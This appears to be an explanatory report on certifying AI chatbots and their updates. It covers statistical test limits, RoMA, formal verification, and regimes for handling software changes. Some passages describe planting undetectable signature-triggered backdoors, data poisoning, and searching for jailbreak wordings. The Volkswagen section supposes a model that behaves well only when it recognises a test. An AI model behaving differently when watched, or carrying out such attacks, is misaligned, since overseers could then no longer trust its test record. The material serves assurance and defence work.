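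*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured this effect. Its models answered a question only if their stated confidence was above a threshold, which was meant to keep errors below 20%. The researchers chose thresholds on ARC, a set of school science questions, and then used them without recalibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% limit on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the TruthfulQA questions and got about half of its answers wrong.

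*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

The bound is also of little help against users who search for failures. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's address. An ordinary customer will probably never type one, but an attacker whose program tries 10,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse that wording and publish it, and the failure rate among people who copy it may be close to 100%.

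New methods of attack also appear after the laboratory has finished testing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks against language models in 2023–2025 and more than 200 on defences. A laboratory should hire its own attackers, because they find faults that random questions miss. But the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to their results, since they don't sample at random. If they find nothing after a month, that shows only that those particular people couldn't break the chatbot in that time.

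### A proposal for a numerical limit

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but set no limit on how often they may fail. Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want a public authority to set that limit before anyone tests a system.

The authority would set $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability that the system's output falls outside its certified behaviour, and $\varepsilon$, the range of inputs over which this limit must hold, including variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare $\delta$ to the limit for critical aircraft functions, such as flight control, which may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They also compare it to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

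A laboratory can measure how often a braking system misses a pedestrian, but it has no special authority to say what rate is acceptable, which is a political decision. Once the measured rate and the acceptable rate are both public, a second laboratory can repeat the test and confirm or refute the result.

The measurement uses a method called RoMA, which needs the system's confidence scores but no access to its weights:

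1. The tester takes an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many random variations of it within $\varepsilon$.
2. For each variation, the tester records the highest score that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and rescales them if they don't.
4. From the curve, the tester calculates the probability that a wrong answer's score will cross a set threshold.

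If the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50, a failing score is at least six standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that happens about one time in a billion. A related method, gRoMA, repeats the procedure for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

A tester can therefore get an estimate of one in a billion from perhaps 1,000 images, whereas the rule of three would require three billion. The smaller sample is enough only if the bell curve also accounts for the rare failures. If one variation in a million triggers some unrelated fault, 1,000 images have only a 0.1% chance of including it, and the curve may still fit the tested images perfectly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which could lead a tester to certify an unsafe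 system.

The evidence offered for RoMA's accuracy comes from networks with about 300 neurons, small enough for researchers to calculate the exact failure rate. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a system that works 95% of the time from one that works 90% of the time, but it is weak support for a claim that a system fails only once in a billion times.

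### The braking example

Levy and Perl apply their framework to a car's automatic emergency braking. They adopt the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three problems: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The total risk must satisfy

$$\sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta,$$

where $\omega_i$ is how often the car meets problem $i$. A rare problem may therefore have a higher failure rate than a constant one. Electronic noise is always present, so its $\omega$ is 1 and its failure rate has to be below one in a billion.

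The example is only an illustration, and Levy and Perl didn't measure a failure rate for any real braking system. They write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind gRoMA's error margin, to work out in advance how many samples it needs, but they don't give the number. For a margin $t$ at 99% confidence, the formula requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}.$$

With $t = 10^{-9}$, the test needs about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ photographs, which would take about 73,000 years at a million photographs per second. A margin of one percentage point needs about 23,000 photographs, so the framework could support modest limits, but not the limit in its example.

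Language models are harder still to test this way. When researchers tested them with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a bell curve, even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still accurate in the two cases the researchers could check exactly (94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%), but the formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl suggest changing $\varepsilon$ to a kind of variation that produces a bell curve, such as swapping words for others with similar meanings. This may restore the guarantee, but it would not cover typing errors, which the parcel chatbot's customers will still make.

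The framework also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside $\varepsilon$. Its main contribution is to require somebody to choose and publish $\delta$, which would be useful with any method of measurement.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A dishonest developer might give a model a backdoor, a secret rule that makes it misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect.

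One of their constructions uses a digital signature. Suppose a bank buys a model that decides on loan applications. The developer has added a hidden part that checks whether the last digits of the figures in each application form a valid signature on the rest of the application. If they do, the model approves the loan. The developer has the private key, so it can get any application approved by changing a few digits. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an application, so running three billion test applications instead of 3,000 would barely improve the chance of finding the backdoor.

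An examiner with access to the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. Another construction prevents this for some algorithms that learn from random features, which means they transform the data with randomly chosen functions and then train a simple model on the result. The developer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. Even somebody with the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell the backdoored model from one trained without tampering.

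Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, as most modern cryptography does. The second result covers only random-feature methods, which are much simpler than the training of a large language model. The results show what a dishonest developer could do, but they don't estimate how often anyone does it.

Later work has extended the threat and found limits to it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites Draguns and colleagues, who wrote a backdoor directly into a model's weights, and Christiano and colleagues, who found that some backdoors cannot be defended against if the attacker can choose the model's function directly. Kaneko's own result concerns attackers who can only poison the training data by adding maliciously labelled examples.

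The argument is that an attacker who relies on poisoned examples has to teach the model the secret rule. If a model can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can train another model to learn it. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's model won't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. Goldwasser and colleagues' result still holds, because their attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself.

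Kaneko's result gives a laboratory only limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a laboratory that has just received a model from a developer has none. Learning the secret rule is also a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists.

A certifier could require developers to take the random numbers used in training from a public source, which would prevent the tampering in the random-feature construction. But the certifier would have to confirm that the training run used those numbers, and outsiders usually can't repeat a large training run to check.

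### What formal verification can prove

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a given region. The usual approach calculates limits on each value inside the network and follows them through to the output.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how verification can fail on a safe network. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, then adds them. The total is always $2x_1$, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a simple verifier that tracks the range of each value separately uses only the fact that $y_1$ and $y_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, which gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total. If the safe limit is 3, the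 network is safe but the verifier can't prove it.

Better verifiers track how each value depends on the inputs. If the limits are still too loose, they split the problem into smaller cases and check each one. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Memory is also a problem because the usual software has to fit the network and its calculations onto a single GPU.

An annual competition tracks progress in verifying neural networks. The table gives some of the results for the winning program, α,β-CROWN, from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

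| Network | Number of weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice follows set rules for whole ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label stays the same after a tiny change to any or all pixels | 123 proved, 77 unresolved |
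| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label stays the same after small changes to the image | 36 refuted, 9 unresolved |
| Text filters | About 4,000 | Label stays the same throughout a region that contains a sentence's rewordings | 418 proved, 662 refuted |

The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million weights. Size isn't the only difficulty, since the winner left many properties unresolved for much smaller transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but that benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

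Other properties in the competition included limits on a network's output and monotonicity, which means, for example, that a larger input never produces a smaller output. These are all precise statements about numbers, but nobody has a formula for "the chatbot does not give dangerous advice". A proof that a label stays the same also doesn't show that the label was right.

The text filters are the closest of these to a chatbot. They are meant to recognise messages such as requests for medical advice or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the filter classifies the list. The verifier draws a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence and tries to prove that the filter labels every point in the box correctly. It found a wrongly labelled point in 61% of the boxes, though some of those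 points may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover the small filter but not the language model that produces the lists.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs of their own. One of the stronger entrants in the competition gave 94 incorrect results or invalid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require verifiers to output proofs that other software can check. Progress may speed up now that AI can write verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

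### Proofs about language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes verification of all of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The verified property is that the model predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. Verifying this for larger changes will require tighter calculations.

Replacing a word with a synonym is a much larger change. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) wanted verification to cover such replacements in GPT-2 and in models with 1–2 billion weights, but they had to work on one layer at a time because verifiers couldn't handle the complete models. They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21% of cases, and in those cases no verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same.

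Language models contain many attention heads, components that decide which earlier tokens matter for the current one. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that finding the worst-case output of even one head is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is both exact and always fast. The problem becomes manageable if the verifier considers only a fixed list of word substitutions. Ataei's approximate method also gave tighter limits than standard methods on every head of GPT-2, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

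*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that verifiers will eventually prove individual properties of models with billions of weights. Llama 4 Maverick, the model in Anthropic's FlashProve test, has more than 3,000 times as many weights as GPT-2. Certifiers will have to keep relying on testing for some time to assess the behaviour of a whole chatbot.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

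Testing can also fail because the product behaves differently during a test. Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to switch on their full emissions controls only when the software detected an official test. The cars met the US limits in the laboratory, but on the road researchers measured nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the US standard. The US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company of breaking the law in September 2015.

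A hash check would not have exposed this, because the fault was in the certified version, and the software in customers' cars could be identical to it. Reviewers with the source code might have found the instructions that detected a test, much as slot machine reviewers look for cheat codes. A language model's weights contain no such readable instructions, so reviewers could not check them this way.

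AI models increasingly show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, as OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. This could make a clean test record much less informative. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the laboratory's 3,000 questions, only about 30 show how it treats customers, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The laboratory usually won't know what share the model recognised, so it can't simply correct the limit.

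Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars on ordinary roads. A certifier could similarly grade a random sample of the chatbot's real conversations after release. The $3/n$ rule would then apply to actual use in that period, including requests in Polish and any attacks that customers had tried. By then, however, customers have already received any bad answers, and somebody has to read their conversations. Before release, the laboratory can make its tests more like real use, for example by replaying earlier conversations with the customers' consent.

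### Certifying something narrower

A certifier doesn't have to vouch for everything the chatbot might say. It can choose a claim that is easier to check.

One option is to limit the task to a fixed set of inputs. If customers choose from 12 questions on a menu, and a parcel can have 40 possible statuses in five languages, there are only 2,400 combinations. If the engine is repeatable and doesn't choose words at random, the laboratory can run every combination, just as a slot machine reviewer can list every combination of the reels, and it doesn't need a statistical limit. However, the shop may not need a language model to answer only 12 questions.

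Limits on what the chatbot can do are often more practical. The shop could allow the model to request refunds, but have an ordinary program refuse any refund above $20 and stop after 100 refunds in a day. The shop can then lose at most $2,000 a day in refunds whatever the model writes, even if it has an undetectable backdoor, as long as the program works and the model has no other way to pay out money. Reviewers can read the program and test it at both limits.

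A certifier can also make a claim about a filter. Attestation can show that the server loaded the certified filter, and reviewers can check that the code offers no way to bypass it, but how much the filter catches has to be estimated from test samples. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for doing this when the filter is a language model that judges whether a text is an attack. The developer writes several versions of the judge's instructions, and the method uses examples that were not used in writing them to calculate an upper limit on the share of attacks each version misses.

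If a version misses 10 of 1,000 test attacks, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 1.7%. If the developer tried 20 versions and picked the best, its result may be partly luck. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% chance of error among the 20 versions raises the limit to a little over 2%. Both limits assume that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks, but attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

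The main weakness of narrow claims is that they may leave out the harm people care about most. A chatbot correctly certified as only able to read the parcel database may still tell a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. The fewer things a model can do, the easier it is to certify, but many people use general assistants because they can ask them anything.

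## When does a change to the model or its software void the certificate?

A certificate that lists hashes covers one exact version of a service. If somebody corrects a spelling mistake in the parcel chatbot's system prompt, the prompt's hash changes, and strictly speaking the shop is now running an uncertified version. This rule is practical for slot machines because their programs may stay the same for years, but AI services change far more often.

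OpenAI was restricting access to GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, and by November it was publishing safety results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers can see a new name, but they can't see changes made under the same one. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code that chooses Claude's words without renaming the model. Providers also test updates on live services by sending randomly selected users to the new version, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. During such a test, two builds serve customers under the same name, so a certificate for one of them is wrong for some users.

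A workable scheme has to allow some changes without a full reassessment. Other regulators have faced the same problem, and they differ on who decides which changes qualify.

### Who decides that a change is minor

Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, decides case by case whether changes to slot machine code need an independent review. It may require one if the changes affect something the original review covered, such as the path from the random number generator to the outcome. It considers how many changes there are, how complex they are and when the last review took place. It can therefore catch a program that has changed a little at a time, but a manufacturer can't be sure in advance what AGCO will require.

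The rules for US voting machines are more explicit. Under the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Software De Minimis Changes* (2019), the manufacturer explains to an accredited laboratory why a change won't alter how the system works. The laboratory gives its own opinion, with reasons, in writing, but only the commission can approve the change as minor. A minor software change must be confined to a discrete component and not affect vote counting, and the laboratory must be able to check it in less than about 100 hours. The laboratory also submits the hashes of every changed module. Before 2019, the commission used this route mainly for hardware, and any change that needed laboratory testing counted as major. It extended the route to software so that manufacturers could respond faster to security threats and new local requirements.

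This route can be quick. *CBG-CV25-9* (jle, 2026), a repost of a commission record, describes a change that let a voting system's software use a sensor already built into the certified machine. The manufacturer submitted the change on 20 August 2026, and the commission approved it the next day. However, the commission's current definition of a minor change, in *Engineering Change Orders* (2025), mentions hardware, documentation and data but not software.

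For cryptographic modules, the laboratory assesses each change, and NIST's validation programme can overrule it. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (May 2025) lists 12 kinds of submission. If a change doesn't affect security, the laboratory confirms this, for example by comparing the old and new source code. If a change does affect security, the vendor can submit an "update" instead of seeking full validation, as long as it has changed less than 30% of the module's security features. The laboratory counts algorithms, services, self-tests and some other features separately, so a vendor that changes two of ten security services has changed 20% of its services. The laboratory then repeats the tests for every requirement the change affects and runs a standard set of regression tests, which check that the rest of the module still works. Some changes, including fixes for published security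 flaws and changes to the module's casing, have separate routes without the 30% limit.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can decide whether to allow a change to a medical device before the manufacturer makes it. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), the manufacturer of a device that uses AI can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each, although other changes may still need one. In effect, the manufacturer judges each update itself, using test methods that the FDA has already reviewed.

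### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. According to Schnurr, EU product rules don't generally require a company to repeat tests of anything the modification leaves unaffected. A customer who makes the modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

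The provider makes the first judgment, and the Act doesn't give it a numerical threshold like NIST's 30%. Schnurr asks, for example, what happens if a retailer uses a vendor-provided setting to lower the score job applicants need to be shortlisted. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews.

The Act has its own version of the FDA's plan. For systems that keep learning in use, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes from reassessment if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. The FDA can reject a plan that is too vague, but most providers of high-risk AI assess their own systems, so they would approve their own plans.

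The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and don't qualify. The Commission already issued guidance in July 2026 on the same term in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. That guidance contains 67 practical examples on this and other questions (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

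Older AI systems are exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly, which requires a similar judgment. Law firms differ on which systems count as older. The Mondaq briefing uses the postponed start date, but Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* notes that the provisions still refer to 2 August 2026. If the earlier date applies, an employer that installs a hiring program in November 2027 won't get the exemption.

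### When only the surroundings change

A certified system can also become less safe while its own software stays the same. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The rating system's maker retrains it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The ward system now gets ratings that differ from those it was tested with, so it may work less well, even though all its hashes still match.

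The parcel chatbot could go wrong in the same way. If the courier starts using the status "held" for parcels in customs, the chatbot might tell customers that their parcels are lost. A certificate can guard against this by stating when it is valid, such as only while the courier uses its current list of status codes.

### The proposal in "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a certificate with stated conditions for the most capable AI models. It borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. While training the model, the developer would agree with a federal regulator on safety requirements and experiments to test each one. Most requirements for aircraft are standard, but regulators add special conditions for unusual features; the Airbus A380 had 32 such conditions. Similarly, if a model proved able to browse the internet by itself, the regulator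 could require it to respect websites' limits on automated visitors.

A developer whose model passes would receive two documents. A "model deployment card" would set out where and how the developer may use the model, and any other use would be illegal. It could also require outside monitoring, a shutdown procedure or security measures at the data centre. "Instructions for continued safety" would set out duties that last as long as the model is in use, including incident reports and periodic tests with the latest techniques. Periodic tests are useful because a model can become more dangerous without changing, for example when somebody writes better software for it to use. The certificate wouldn't need regular renewal, but the regulator would inspect the developer and could suspend or revoke the certificate.

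A developer that fine-tunes the model before approval has to repeat a large representative sample of the tests it has already done. After approval, a developer that wants to fix a safety problem by fine-tuning notifies the regulator and generally keeps the model running while a sample of the tests is repeated. The size of the sample depends on how significant the change is.

This lets the developer fix a dangerous fault immediately, but customers may use the changed model before anyone has retested it. It is also hard to know how significant a change is before testing it. The proposal covers models rather than the products that other companies build with them, so the shop's system prompt and filters would need a separate certificate. According to the proposal, regulators also don't yet have a good way to stop a developer from deploying a different model from the approved one.

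### Four changes to the parcel chatbot

Suppose the shop has a certificate for its chatbot, which uses a model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. It now wants to make four changes:

| Change | Hashes that change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Two-line security patch to the inference engine | Engine image | An attack on the repaired flaw, and a replay of recorded conversations. Behaviour tests only if the replay gives different results |
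| One new sentence in the system prompt | System prompt | All behaviour tests of the finished chatbot |
| 4-bit weights | Weights, and often the engine's start-up options | All behaviour tests, including accuracy and tool calls |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 old customer conversations | Weights, or a new file of extra weights | All behaviour tests, attacks on the safeguards, and attempts to extract customers' details |

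The security patch is the easiest to assess because reviewers can read it. If it only adds a password check, the model's calculations should not change. The laboratory can confirm this by running recorded conversations through the old and new engines, with the same seeds and the same type of GPU, and comparing the results bit for bit. The comparison should cover many batch sizes, since Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only at some of them. If the results match, the earlier behaviour tests should still hold.

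A developer might add this sentence to a chatbot's system prompt: "Never leave a customer without an answer." It takes up 41 bytes, about three billionths of the size of the weights, but it is included in every conversation. A chatbot that used to say it couldn't find a parcel might start making up delivery dates. Reviewers can read the new sentence, but they can't tell from it how the model will behave.

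The 4-bit version replaces almost all of the 14 gigabytes of weights, though most answers may stay much the same. Even then, a serious fault may not show up in the average results. A malicious developer can prepare weights that misbehave only after quantization, so the laboratory can't assume that the 4-bit version is as safe as the original.

Fine-tuning may not change the size of the weights file. The shop could also store what the model has learned in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the engine combines with the originals. The hash of the original weights would then still match, and the change would show only in a manifest with a line for adapters. *Certified Safe* cites research in which fine-tuning removed GPT-4's safeguards, so the laboratory should check that the chatbot still refuses dangerous requests, even though the shop only wanted to teach it about parcels.

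The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its effect. NIST's 30% rule works better for cryptographic modules because a laboratory can list a module's security features and see which ones a change affects. Nobody can make such a list for a language model's weights. Unless the change is an engine patch that leaves the calculations unchanged, a certifier has to test the new version to find out whether the change was minor.

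### Security patches that cannot wait

Suppose a flaw in the chatbot's engine becomes public, and each day there is a 1% chance (an invented figure) that an attacker uses it. If the shop has to wait 30 days for permission to install the patch, the chance of an attack is about 26%. After 250 days it is about 92%. An Intel cryptographic module waited that long for NIST's review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The whole process took at least 341 days. Another *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs shows that a SUSE Linux module was still waiting after 1,093 days.

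Part of the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers. NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that once the laboratory has paid the fee, NIST assigns the review as resources become available. Software can change a lot in the meantime. In February 2026, version 1.0.0 of the Go programming language's cryptographic module was still under review while its maintainers prepared version 1.26.0 for certification, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026).

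An industry group spent two years designing a faster way to certify security fixes, and it took effect in May 2018, according to Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018). NIST also waived its fee for these fixes under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to encourage vendors to make them, according to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020).

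The 2025 manual keeps a fast route for fixing published flaws. The laboratory confirms that the vendor changed only what was needed to fix the flaw, then repeats the affected tests and runs a set of regression tests. The vendor doesn't have to meet most guidance issued since its original application, so unrelated new rules are less likely to delay the patch. Once NIST approves the new version, it normally removes the vulnerable one from the certificate. Otherwise customers could keep running software with a known flaw and still call it certified.

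Even a fast route takes time, and attestation could make the delay worse. If customers' apps accept only builds that the laboratory has signed, they will refuse a patched server until the laboratory signs the new manifest. To solve this, the laboratory could sign a provisional manifest valid for perhaps two weeks within hours and record it in the public transparency log, then replay the recorded conversations and run any other tests it needs. If the patched version failed, the shop shouldn't simply go back to the vulnerable one, but it could switch off refunds or other risky features until it had a better patch.

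NIST already issues provisional certificates to shorten its queue. An "interim validation" lasts two years instead of the usual five, and the vendor can later convert it to a full validation. NIST relies more on the laboratory's work and does less checking of its own, so the laboratory's independence matters more.

### Automated retesting

NIST also wants to automate more of its reviews. Under a draft guide, laboratories would submit test evidence in a standard format that software can check, the news site ThreatCluster reports in *NIST Modernizes Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

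AI behaviour tests are well suited to automation, since a small model on a GPU can answer 3,000 test questions in just over an hour. Grading the answers and looking for new attacks would take longer, but the shop could still get a same-day result for a routine change to its system prompt.

The shop and the laboratory could agree in advance on which changes need only the automated tests, as in an FDA plan. For example, the plan could let the shop edit the chatbot's instructions about delivery times, as long as the new build passes all 3,000 questions. If the build failed, or if the shop changed the weights, the laboratory would do a full assessment. The laboratory should keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise, the shop could keep rewording its prompt until the chatbot passed those particular questions.

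Small changes can also add up. Suppose the laboratory picks 3,000 random requests that the certified build handled correctly, and the updated build handles them all correctly too. By the rule of three, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the update broke no more than about 0.1% of such requests. If it compares each update only with the version before it, ten updates could each pass this test and together break about 1% of the requests. The laboratory should therefore keep a copy of the build it originally certified and compare every update with that.
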